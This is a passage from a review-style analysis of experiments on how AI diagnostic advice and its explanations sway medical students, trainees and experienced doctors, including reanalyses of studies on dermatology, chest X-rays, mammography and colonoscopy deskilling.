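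Students given correct explanations scored only 23% and chose the targeted wrong option just as often. Someone who believed every correct explanation, and could tell which option it supported, would have scored close to 100%. The low score can't be because these students ignore explanations, since the group given misleading ones followed them 64% of the time. The correct explanations probably pointed less plainly to an answer than the misleading ones did. If so, Teng and colleagues' conclusion that falsehoods harm more than correct guidance helps depends partly on how the two sets were written.

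Every group that saw the wrong answer also saw an argument for it, so the trial can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the answer itself. The trial also reports no later test without the explanations, so nobody knows whether students who accepted a false argument about a disease still believed it a week later, which is what a teacher would most want to find out.

### The same advice with and without reasons

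Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, ran the missing comparison, using a model's real mistakes instead of invented ones. They recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan. Each student read 15 cases and chose the right drug from five options, so the task was more about treatment than diagnosis. The cases came from a bank of 817 questions, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had answered 73.4% of the bank correctly. The students averaged 61.7% on ten questions of the same type.

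For each case, students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4o's advice, with or without an explanation, and divided the points again. Accuracy was the average number of points on the correct drug. Explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when the advice was right and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the advice was wrong. Both differences were significant, and the second clearly supports the persuasion prediction.

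The commit-first design makes it possible to see who was harmed.

| Student's first choice | GPT-4o's advice | Accuracy with advice only | Accuracy with advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations helped students most when they had first chosen the wrong drug and harmed them most when they had first chosen the right one, by about 14 points in each case. Most of the harm from wrong advice came from the recommendation itself, because accuracy among students who were right at first fell to 35.7% even when the advice came without an explanation.

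Khanna and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how people update their beliefs. A model that is right 73% of the time, and otherwise equally likely to name any of the four wrong drugs, should change a student's odds on the recommended drug like this:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{0.73}{0.27/4}\times w$$

The fraction is about 10.8. The weight $w$ is 1 for advice without reasons and larger for advice with a persuasive explanation. Suppose a student puts 60% on the right drug and 10% on each of the others, and the AI recommends one of those others. The odds on the AI's choice rise from 1:9 to 1.2:1, or 55%, which leaves 30% on the right drug. If an explanation doubles the weight, the AI's choice rises to 71% and the right drug falls to 20%. These figures are invented, but they are close to the real ones in the third row of the table.

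Explanations add as much weight to right advice as to wrong advice, which is why the gains and losses are so similar. In the model, explanations are assumed to be equally persuasive whether the advice is right or wrong, because a language model writes just as fluently about a wrong drug as about a right one. A human colleague who was unsure might hesitate or hedge.

The example also shows that accepting a wrong answer can be reasonable. A student who reasoned perfectly and knew the AI's record would still have moved to the wrong drug. Over-trust means shifting further than that student would have. When the AI gave wrong advice without explanations, students shifted their points as if it were right 76% of the time; with explanations, the figure was 79%. When the advice was right, the figures were 84% and 88%. So students gave the AI too much weight even without explanations, and explanations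 added a few percentage points.

Confidence also rose slightly when the advice was wrong. The increase was about the same as going from 91% to 94% confidence in one drug, with the remaining percentage assigned to another.

Half the students saw percentages with the advice, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. Khanna and colleagues report that explanations of wrong advice did more harm when percentages were shown, lowering scores by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points without them. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. The difference of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 3.2, so it may be chance, and their tables give different counts of wrong recommendations (1,028 in one, 1,156 in another). In cases where the advice was wrong, students who saw both percentages and explanations also did better than students who saw explanations alone, at 11.6% against 7.3%.

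### Wrong answers with accurate explanations

An explanation can be accurate even when the answer is wrong. A model might correctly describe hazy patches in both lungs but conclude that the patient is bleeding into the lungs when the cause is pneumonia. A model can also reach the right diagnosis but describe a sign that isn't there. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) separated these two kinds of error in a study of chest X-rays with 85 doctors and medical students. The researchers mainly sought people who had learned to read chest X-rays but didn't specialise in them.

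Each participant judged 80 films. For each film, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia or fluid overload, and the participant answered that it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestions appeared alone for 20 films, with a Grad-CAM heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20 and with both for 20. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but the same network made all the suggestions. The researchers chose films so that 70% of the suggestions were right, so about six in each set of 20 were wrong.

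Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, on a scale from 1 to 7. Splitting the ratings at the midpoint of the sample gives four combinations, with the study's names for them:

| | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate explanation | Revealing | Confusing |
| More accurate explanation | Misleading | Convincing |

Averaged over all the films, no explanation format was significantly better than another. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who had only text were 7.3 points less accurate than those who had text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who had only a heatmap. The worst combination was a wrong suggestion with a fairly accurate text, where participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

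The heatmap results fit the first prediction better. Heatmaps helped people catch a wrong suggestion when the map highlighted the wrong place, and accept a correct one when it highlighted the right place. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points when a correct suggestion came with a misplaced map or a wrong suggestion came with a well-placed one. People given only text explanations tended to agree with the suggestion whatever the quality of the text, which helped them when a correct suggestion came with a poor explanation and hurt them when the suggestion was wrong.

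Text combined with a heatmap did best when the explanation and the suggestion were both good or both bad, scoring 6.3 points above no explanation and 7.1 above text alone. Kayser and colleagues think people combined the two sources. This supports pairing text with a picture. However, many of these differences only just reached significance, and the study made many comparisons, so the exact sizes shouldn't carry much weight.

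Participants ranked text explanations first and heatmaps last, and thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, though the two were equally accurate. A designer who relied on these opinions would have been misled. Instructors who vet text explanations only by checking that every statement is true would approve the ones that misled people most, so someone would also need to check the diagnosis.

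### Heatmaps from a biased model

The heatmaps in Kayser and colleagues' study helped somewhat with ordinary mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested heatmaps on a model with a built-in bias, which ought to be the easiest kind of fault for an explanation to reveal. In the study, 457 clinicians from hospitals in 13 American states diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Six of the cases included AI predictions, which were shown with or without heatmaps at random.

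Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy from 73.0% to 61.7%. When heatmaps were added, accuracy was 63.9%. That difference was not significant and, even if real, recovers only about a fifth of the loss. With the unbiased model, clinicians who saw predictions and heatmaps were 4.4 points more accurate than with no AI.

The heatmaps did, in a sense, reveal the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Doctors know that thin bones aren't a sign of lung disease. But a heatmap shows only a location, and bone and lung overlap almost everywhere on a chest film, so a reader who expects the model to use the lungs can easily assume that it does. This may be why the experiment supported neither prediction. The heatmaps didn't protect clinicians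 from the model's bias, but they didn't measurably worsen its effect either.

Explanations that mark a place on an image may still affect how readily people go along with a model. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and Saria, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation on chest X-rays. A local explanation marks the region of the patient's film that led to the diagnosis. A global explanation shows how the model reaches that diagnosis in general, by comparing the film with a prototype, a typical example of the disease. Radiologists and other physicians placed more "simple trust" in local explanations, whether the AI was right or wrong, though the difference was only just significant (adjusted p = 0.048).

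The type of explanation also affected how well physicians diagnosed, but it made no significant difference to how confident they felt or how useful they found the AI. Prinster and colleagues therefore conclude that physicians can be influenced without being aware of it. The extra trust that came with local explanations did not depend on whether the AI was right, which is a concern for heatmaps because they are also local explanations.

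In other studies, explanations made little difference. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map added, but the last increase was not statistically significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced their choices, but adding a list of the most important features did not increase that influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had affected their doses.

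### Radiologists who did better with reasons

The best case for explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026). They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years in medicine and gave them 20 cases from the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis.

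One group worked without AI. The other three each received GPT-4's advice in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought). The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than the group given only an answer (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than the group given five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the model's errors.

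Part of the gain came from GPT-4 giving better answers when asked to reason step by step. It got 16 of the 20 cases right in that format and 15 when it gave a bare answer. One more correct case adds 5 points for a reader who always follows the advice. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points could come from the better answers rather than the explanation.

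Spitzer and colleagues accounted for differences in correctness between the formats in two ways, with conflicting results. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct (p = 0.016). The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. On those cases, the step-by-step group scored 94.0%, the bare-answer group 89.6% and the group shown five diagnoses 95.8%. As they point out, this stricter comparison excludes the cases where the advice made most difference. It also leaves groups of 23 to 30 people with scores near the maximum, so a real benefit would be hard to detect.

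What the radiologists did with the wrong answers is more telling. The published percentages and group sizes make it possible to recover the counts:

| Format | Wrong answers by GPT-4 | Times radiologists gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no reasoning | 5 of 20 cases | 34 of 120 (28%) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 cases | 28 of 92 (30%) |
| Five diagnoses | 7 of 20 cases | 163 of 210 (78%) |

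Step-by-step reasoning appeared to protect radiologists from the model's errors better than the list of five did, but no better than a bare answer. The wrong cases differed between formats, so small differences mean little. Still, these counts don't support the idea that reasons helped radiologists catch errors they would otherwise have missed. At best, reasons did no harm on wrong cases and made radiologists slightly more willing to accept right answers. That is a good outcome, and much better than the one for the students in Wuhan.

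The count for the list is high partly because it uses only the first of the five diagnoses, though the paper reports similar results for the whole list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering other diagnoses. This is awkward for teaching because listing possible diagnoses is a standard exercise for students, and the chatbot in the rheumatology trial by Roemer and colleagues gave its lists in this form.

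A second favourable result comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays with the help of an AI. Those who saw explanations as well as the AI's output averaged 83.8% balanced accuracy (the average of the share of diseased films caught and the share of healthy films passed), against 79.1% for those who saw only the output (p = 0.010). Both groups caught 90.4% of the diseased films, so the gain must have come from the healthy ones, where the figures work out at about 77% passed with explanations and 68% without. This would fit with explanations helping radiologists to dismiss false alarms, and it is the best evidence among these studies that experts can use an explanation to find a mistake.

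### Why the results differ

The readers' experience may explain why the results differ. The two favourable trials tested radiologists, while the clearest harm was among students. Similarly, Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that in a dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, written explanations of wrong answers lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21% but left physicians' accuracy steady. Experience can't fully explain the difference, though, because Jabbour and colleagues tested practising clinicians, and heatmaps didn't protect them from the model's errors.

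A second difference is whether the reader could check the reason against anything. A radiologist who reads that there is a mass in the left kidney can look at the kidney, but a student who reads that a certain drug is first choice for a certain patient can check that only against memory. A student who doesn't remember the relevant facts has only the argument to judge by. Heatmaps, which show only a location, fall in between.

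*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations designed to be checked against the X-ray and recorded where people looked. Fifty-six medical students, residents and senior doctors judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lung, with AI advice that was wrong on six. Half the participants could open a card that named a region to inspect and a sign to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung. The card had no heatmap or confidence score.

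When the advice was wrong, people with the card looked back and forth between the advice and the film 8.5 times per case and spent 5.1 seconds on the film, compared with 6.0 times and 4.3 seconds for people without it. They rejected the wrong advice in 56.5% of cases, compared with 51.2%. The difference was only 9 answers, with 168 in each group, and Han and colleagues don't treat it as an improvement in diagnosis. A checkable reason got people to look again, but they still had to recognise a blunted angle, and looking again did not clearly lead them to the right answer.

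The share of wrong cases affects the overall result even when it changes nothing about a single case. If explanations add $g$ points when the model is right and cost $h$ points when it is wrong, and the model is right in a share $p$ of cases, then

$$\text{net effect}=p\,g-(1-p)\,h,\qquad\text{which is zero when}\quad p=\frac{h}{g+h}$$

With Khanna and colleagues' figures ($g=6.3$, $h=4.9$), explanations help on average once the model is right more than 44% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy was well above that, and the net gain was 3.3 points. The figures from Teng and colleagues ($g=2$, $h=12$) put the break-even point at 86%, although their comparison was with no AI at all. Two studies can therefore find the same kind of harm but differ on whether explanations help overall.

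Researchers choose that share, and often choose it high.

| Study | Share of wrong answers | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | All or none, depending on the group | Written to mislead |
| Kayser and colleagues | 30% | The model's own, with films chosen to fix the share |
| Khanna and colleagues | 27% | GPT-4o's own |
| Han and colleagues | 25% | The correct label, reversed |
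| Spitzer and colleagues | 20% to 35%, depending on the format | GPT-4's own |

Current models make fewer mistakes on exam-style cases than GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the effects in Wuhan stayed the same and the model were right 95% of the time, the net gain from explanations would rise from 3.3 points to 5.7. But the effects might change, because people who rarely see an error may check less, and the cases a better model gets wrong are likely to be ones a trainee can't judge either.

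Planted errors differ from real ones in kind as well as number. An explanation written to mislead is probably more persuasive than a typical mistake, and Teng and colleagues accept that entirely false explanations may overstate the harm from real ones, which mix true and false. Reversed labels may understate the harm, since they can put a wrong answer on a film that is easy to read. Planted errors can also mislead doctors trained in the limits of AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Those whose version contained deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse. Both groups could consult the chatbot, so the trial measures the effect of bad advice and not of the reasons given for it.

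Experiments that use the models' own errors better reflect what a student will meet, and their results differ between groups of readers. In the study by Khanna and colleagues, students scored about 5 points lower on cases the model got wrong when its advice came with reasons. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists copied wrong answers about as often with reasons as without. The student result is more relevant to trainees, but it concerns text about drugs. For images, the study by Kayser and colleagues suggests that text explanations do less harm when a heatmap shows where to check them.

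## Are trainees misled more easily than experienced doctors?

The students most misled by explanations were choosing drugs in Wuhan, while the radiologists who were misled less were reading scans in the United States. The difference could come from experience, the task or the AI. A fairer comparison gives people at different career stages the same cases and the same advice.

### Students and physicians with the same skin images

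*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, is the largest such comparison, with 153 primary care physicians, who had been in practice for an average of six years, and 320 medical students. Each participant looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions, without patient history, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI diagnosed an average of 9.5 of the 12 correctly.

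All participants saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The researchers randomly assigned them to see nothing else, or to also see a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a text rationale. An image-reading network made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that newer models have long surpassed, then wrote a rationale for each one, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made these rationales sound more confident.

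The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The AI raised the accuracy of the physicians' first diagnosis by 21.5 percentage points, from 11.5%. Their accuracy rose most when the AI gave only a diagnosis (25.8 points) and least when it added a text rationale (17.7 points), but that difference was not significant. Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it.

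Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects physicians from the AI's mistakes. This may be true, but physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have very little accuracy to lose. About half of them answered before seeing the AI, and each met about 2.5 cases in which it was wrong. If they did as well on those cases as on the others, the number of times that a physician was first right and the AI wrong was only about

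$$76.5\times2.5\times0.115\approx 22$$

Each of the four kinds of explanation provided five or six chances to see a physician give up a correct diagnosis. Accuracy also doesn't measure how often a physician replaces one wrong diagnosis with a different wrong diagnosis from the AI.

The study's 623 lay volunteers had a much easier task than the physicians, telling melanomas from harmless moles. They were right 69.7% of the time on their own, so their accuracy had much more room to fall. A wrong answer from the AI lowered it by 14.6 points when it came alone and by 21.1 points when it came with a text rationale, so most of the drop came from the answer itself. Because the tasks differed so much in difficulty, we can learn little about expertise by comparing the volunteers with the physicians, and the comparison between students and physicians is more useful.

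### Counting people who always defer

Xu and colleagues compared how readily people followed the AI by counting "deferential" participants, those who got no case right when the AI was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0, p = 0.037). People with more expertise in skin disease were also less likely to be deferential (p = 0.005).

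The trouble with this measure is that it can't tell trust from ignorance. Most participants met only two or three wrong suggestions, and someone who ignores the AI entirely can easily get two or three hard cases wrong. If that person is right with probability $a$ on each of $n$ such cases, the chance of being counted as deferential is

$$(1-a)^n$$

A physician who is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance of getting both of two cases wrong and a 69% chance of getting all of three wrong. So most physicians at this accuracy would count as fully deferential even if they never looked at the AI's answer.

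A slightly less knowledgeable group would have a higher share even if it trusted the AI no more than the other group did. Lowering unaided accuracy from 11.5% to 8% raises the share by 6 to 9 points, about as much as the observed gap between students and physicians. This count is therefore weak evidence that students defer to the AI more than physicians do, although they may.

Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the people who deferred most to the AI did worst without it. Among the physicians, the deferential ones started about 19 points lower. As with the study's previous result, some of this gap follows from how the deferential group is defined, since anyone who knows the diseases well is likely to get at least one of the AI's wrong cases right and so leave the group.

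### Seeing the AI's answer first

Half the participants, chosen at random, diagnosed each image before seeing the AI's output. The other half saw the output first, gave a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the AI hidden. Random assignment should roughly balance differences in knowledge between the groups, so the count of participants who deferred to the AI is more trustworthy here.

Showing the AI first raised that count even among physicians. The increase was largest, at 19 points, for those who saw text rationales. Yet among physicians who answered before seeing the AI, those with text rationales were the least likely to be fully deferential, though the difference was not significant. A physician who has already settled on a diagnosis can compare the rationale with it, while one who reads the rationale first may start looking for the features it mentions. Columbia University quotes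 Xu as calling the effect a form of automation bias.

However, the 153 physicians were split across eight conditions, so each condition had about 19 people, and 19 points is only three or four of them. Among lay volunteers, the average increase was 8.4 points and not significant. The order also did not change overall accuracy once everyone had both looked at the image alone and seen the AI's answer. For physicians, the difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval from 9 points worse to 5 points better). The order may matter mainly when the AI is wrong, and there were few such cases.

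### Good and faulty advice at different levels

In the skin cancer study by Tschandl and colleagues, people with less experience gained more from seeing the AI's probabilities for seven diagnoses, though the correlation between experience and gain was weak (−0.18). The least experienced changed their first diagnosis in 26.0% of cases, while experts did so in 14.7%.

Experts and beginners differed more clearly in how they treated their own confidence. Experts gained 13.4 points from the AI on cases they were unsure about and nothing on those they felt sure of. When the AI disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 54% of the time if unsure and 30% of the time if confident. Beginners tended to accept the AI's answer in such cases even when they had been confident. However, the researchers inferred confidence from how quickly each person answered, rather than asking them, and a beginner may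 answer quickly without being sure.

Tschandl and colleagues then altered the advice in cases where the AI had given the correct diagnosis the highest probability, moving that probability to a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis. The 155 people in this experiment had a median gain of 9.5 points with normal advice and a loss of 6.3 points with the altered advice. People at every level of experience lost accuracy, including those with more than ten years in the field, although there were only 14 of them.

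In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a clearer difference between experience levels. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
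|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a supervisor who watched only those cases would have thought the beginners as good as colleagues with 15 years' experience. In the 12 cases with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating between two and three times on average, and very experienced ones between five and six times. The beginners also shifted their ratings further towards suggestions that were too high.

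The radiologists rated every mammogram with a suggestion, so the experiment can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the benefit of right advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated and that the initial run of correct suggestions served to make it credible. The radiologists therefore had good reason to trust it. Pictures of the interface in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show a heatmap that could be turned off, so the results don't show how people react to an answer without any explanation.

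*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) includes the missing comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the wall of an artery, on 20 brain scans, once with a commercial AI and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The AI marked suspected aneurysms and raised at least one false alarm on half the scans. Three of the readers were residents with up to a year in neuroradiology.

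| | Residents | Radiologists | Neuroradiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aneurysms found without AI | 69% | 97% | 94% |
| Aneurysms found with AI | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| False alarms rated "certainly not an aneurysm", without AI | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| The same, with AI | 7 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| MRI follow-ups recommended for false alarms, without AI | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| The same, with AI | 21 | 9 | 6 |

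The residents gained the most from the AI and were also misled by it the most, in the same sitting. Without the AI, they dismissed the harmless vessels as confidently as the neuroradiologists did, so they knew enough to reject most of its false alarms, but they deferred to it anyway. The study design encouraged this by first showing readers five examples in which the AI was right and instructing them to look at its marks before the scan.

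With three readers per level, one unusually trusting resident could account for much of the effect. The balance between benefit and harm would also differ in a hospital. Ten of the 20 scans contained aneurysms that the AI had found, but only about 2% of people have one. Kim and colleagues note that when a disease is this rare, even an accurate test raises more false alarms than true ones, and the residents did badly on false alarms.

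### Explanations for readers with less experience

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) compared people at different levels of expertise, as these experiments did, but also varied the explanation. Radiologists and physicians from internal and emergency medicine received a written diagnosis with each chest X-ray, and some of the X-rays also had a mark showing where the finding was. The mark raised non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 points (p = 0.042) and radiologists' by 3.4 points (p = 0.120).

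The two gains are only about 2 points apart, and the paper does not test that difference, though results like this are often cited to show that explanations help beginners more. The radiologists were already close to the maximum score, so a mark could help them less. All the advice was correct, so a physician who believed everything would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore measured how well people use good advice and could not detect over-reliance. The participants were qualified doctors, and a student may know less about chest films than any of them.

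AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues made some of an AI's advice wrong by shifting 30% of its ratings by one category. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three experience levels, read 200 mammograms alone, then with the AI's ratings, and finally with the ratings and Grad-CAM heatmaps. When they saw the ratings without heatmaps, the least experienced pair followed the AI's wrong rating in 41.7% of the altered cases, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced pair. With heatmaps, the figure for the least experienced pair fell to 20.0%, the largest drop of any group.

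The heatmaps always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same 200 mammograms for the third time, so some of that drop could come from knowing the images or having learned to doubt the AI. The gap between the least and most experienced pairs is also small in absolute terms. If the altered cases were evenly divided, the pairs made 25 and 18 errors respectively, out of 60 cases each. If the heatmaps did cause the drop, they would protect the readers who need it most, which is the opposite of what text rationales did to the students in Wuhan.

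### Student radiographers and mammography residents

Other results fit this pattern less well. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. Radiographers take X-rays, and some also report on them, so the students had a similar task to trainee physicians. Participants decided whether X-rays of arms and hands were abnormal, first alone, then with a heatmap, then with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The AI got only 12 of the 21 examinations right.

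The students averaged 47% and the qualified radiographers 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The two groups may still differ, because the confidence interval runs from 3 points in the students' favour to 25 points in the radiographers'. The students said the AI's diagnosis had changed their answer 32.7% of the time, significantly more often than the radiographers (19.3%).

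| Change in accuracy after all the AI feedback | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +13.0 points | +14.7 points |
| AI wrong | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |

Here the less experienced group lost more from wrong advice and gained no more from right advice. The first finding agrees with the mammography results, but the second contradicts the idea that beginners always benefit most. Neither finding is firm. The final scores for wrong advice come from 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers, so a few different answers would change the result. The before and after scores are also not quite comparable, because people judged single images at the start and whole examinations at the end. Many of them used their phones.

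On abnormal examinations, the students' accuracy fell from 63.3% to 50.7% after they saw the heatmap on its own, while the qualified radiographers' accuracy fell from 68.4% to 64.5%. The students had not yet seen the AI's diagnosis, so they had to guess what the coloured area meant, and some may have taken it as a reason to doubt a fracture they had already seen.

Trainees mostly kept their first answers after seeing an AI's output in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026). Ten radiology residents with 3 to 12 months of breast imaging experience rated 223 breasts on mammograms. Four weeks later, they saw the same images with their earlier ratings and the output of an AI that marked and graded suspicious areas. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%.

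Residents changed their classification in only 3.6% of readings when they had given their first answer the top confidence score, and in about a quarter when they had given it one of the two lowest scores. Tschandl and colleagues' experts showed the same pattern, but their beginners did not. One reason may be that the residents could see their earlier answer, which makes people less willing to change it.

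The residents' confidence is more worrying. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, while exact agreement with two expert radiologists barely changed, from 46.6% to 47.6%. In 325 readings only the confidence changed, and in 271 of these the residents gave "trust in AI over initial judgment" as the reason, without having seen anything new on the image. They did improve on the more important question of whether a breast was suspicious enough to consider a biopsy, catching 82.3% of the cases that the experts rated as suspicious, up from 72.0%.

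It is unclear how much of this the AI caused, because no group read the images a second time without it. Residents may well feel more confident and notice more on a second reading after four more weeks of training. The study also had no senior radiologists for comparison, so it can't show that residents are more easily swayed.

### Why beginners can gain the most and lose the most

Advice can only correct a wrong answer, and it can only spoil a right one. Suppose a reader is right alone with probability $a$ and switches to the AI's answer in a share $s$ of disagreements. Then

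$$\text{gain when the AI is right}=(1-a)\,s\qquad\qquad\text{loss when the AI is wrong}=a\,s$$

Three invented readers show how the two sides depend on knowledge and on willingness to switch.

| Reader | Right alone | Switches when the AI disagrees | Gain when the AI is right | Loss when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows almost nothing | 10% | 90% | 81 points | 9 points |
| Trainee | 60% | 60% | 24 points | 36 points |
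| Expert | 90% | 20% | 2 points | 18 points |

When the AI is right, trainees gain more than experts because they have more mistakes to correct and switch to its answer more often. When it is wrong, they lose more only because they switch more often, and the loss is large because they were already right much of the time. Readers who know almost nothing switch most often but lose least, because they have few correct answers to give up. The physicians in the dermatology study were roughly in this position, so their steady accuracy is poor evidence that they resisted the AI. The students whom Teng and colleagues gave misleading explanations were also close to guessing, so they could lose only about 12 points even though most of them followed the false argument. Readers who often know the answer but don't yet trust their own judgment have the most to lose, like the residents who deferred to the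 AI on the brain scans.

It doesn't follow that trainees are foolish to switch. On a question with two possible answers, if the AI is right with probability $m$ and its mistakes are unrelated to the reader's, the chance that it is right when the two disagree is

$$\frac{m(1-a)}{m(1-a)+a(1-m)}$$

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no diagnosis, and its errors are independent of the doctor's. When it disagrees with a trainee who is right 60% of the time, there is a 73% chance that the AI is right, so a trainee who knows nothing more about the case should switch to its answer. For an expert who is right 90% of the time, the chance is 31%, so the expert should not switch. Some of beginners' extra deference is therefore sensible, because they know less, and counting how often they follow the AI overstates their over-trust.

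The sensible policy still leaves the trainee wrong in 27% of the disagreements. To do better, the trainee has to recognise those cases, which takes knowledge of the disease. A resident who has seen fifty broken hips can check an explanation of another, but may not know enough to check an explanation of a rare bone tumour.

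## What happens to skill over months of training with AI?

The knowledge that lets a resident catch an AI's mistakes comes from months of practice. If an AI is on the screen for much of that practice, the knowledge may fade (deskilling) or never develop because the AI did that part of the work from the start (never-skilling). *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar risk, "decoupled learning", in which newcomers who learn a task together with an AI may be unprepared for a larger caseload in real practice.

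A trainee may also learn quickly but mistake some of the model's errors for facts, such as the idea that a chest drain is a sign of a collapsed lung. Three hypothetical doctors show why each problem needs a different test.

| Problem | Unaided accuracy in January | In December | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | 85% | 78% | Testing the same doctor before and after |
| Never-skilling | 60% | 65% | Similar residents who trained without AI and reached 80% |
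| Learning the model's errors | 60% | 78% | Films of the kind that the model gets wrong, such as a healthy lung with a drain |

A before-and-after test would miss never-skilling because the resident in the second row did improve. Researchers have measured deskilling directly, mostly in experienced doctors. A few trials with residents provide evidence about never-skilling because they include a group that trained without AI. None of the studies below tested whether trainees had learned the AI's errors.

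### Experienced doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspected growths on the video without explaining why. The centres used it only on some days.

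The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, p = 0.0089).

All 19 doctors had finished their training. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The study provides no evidence about trainees or about explanations.

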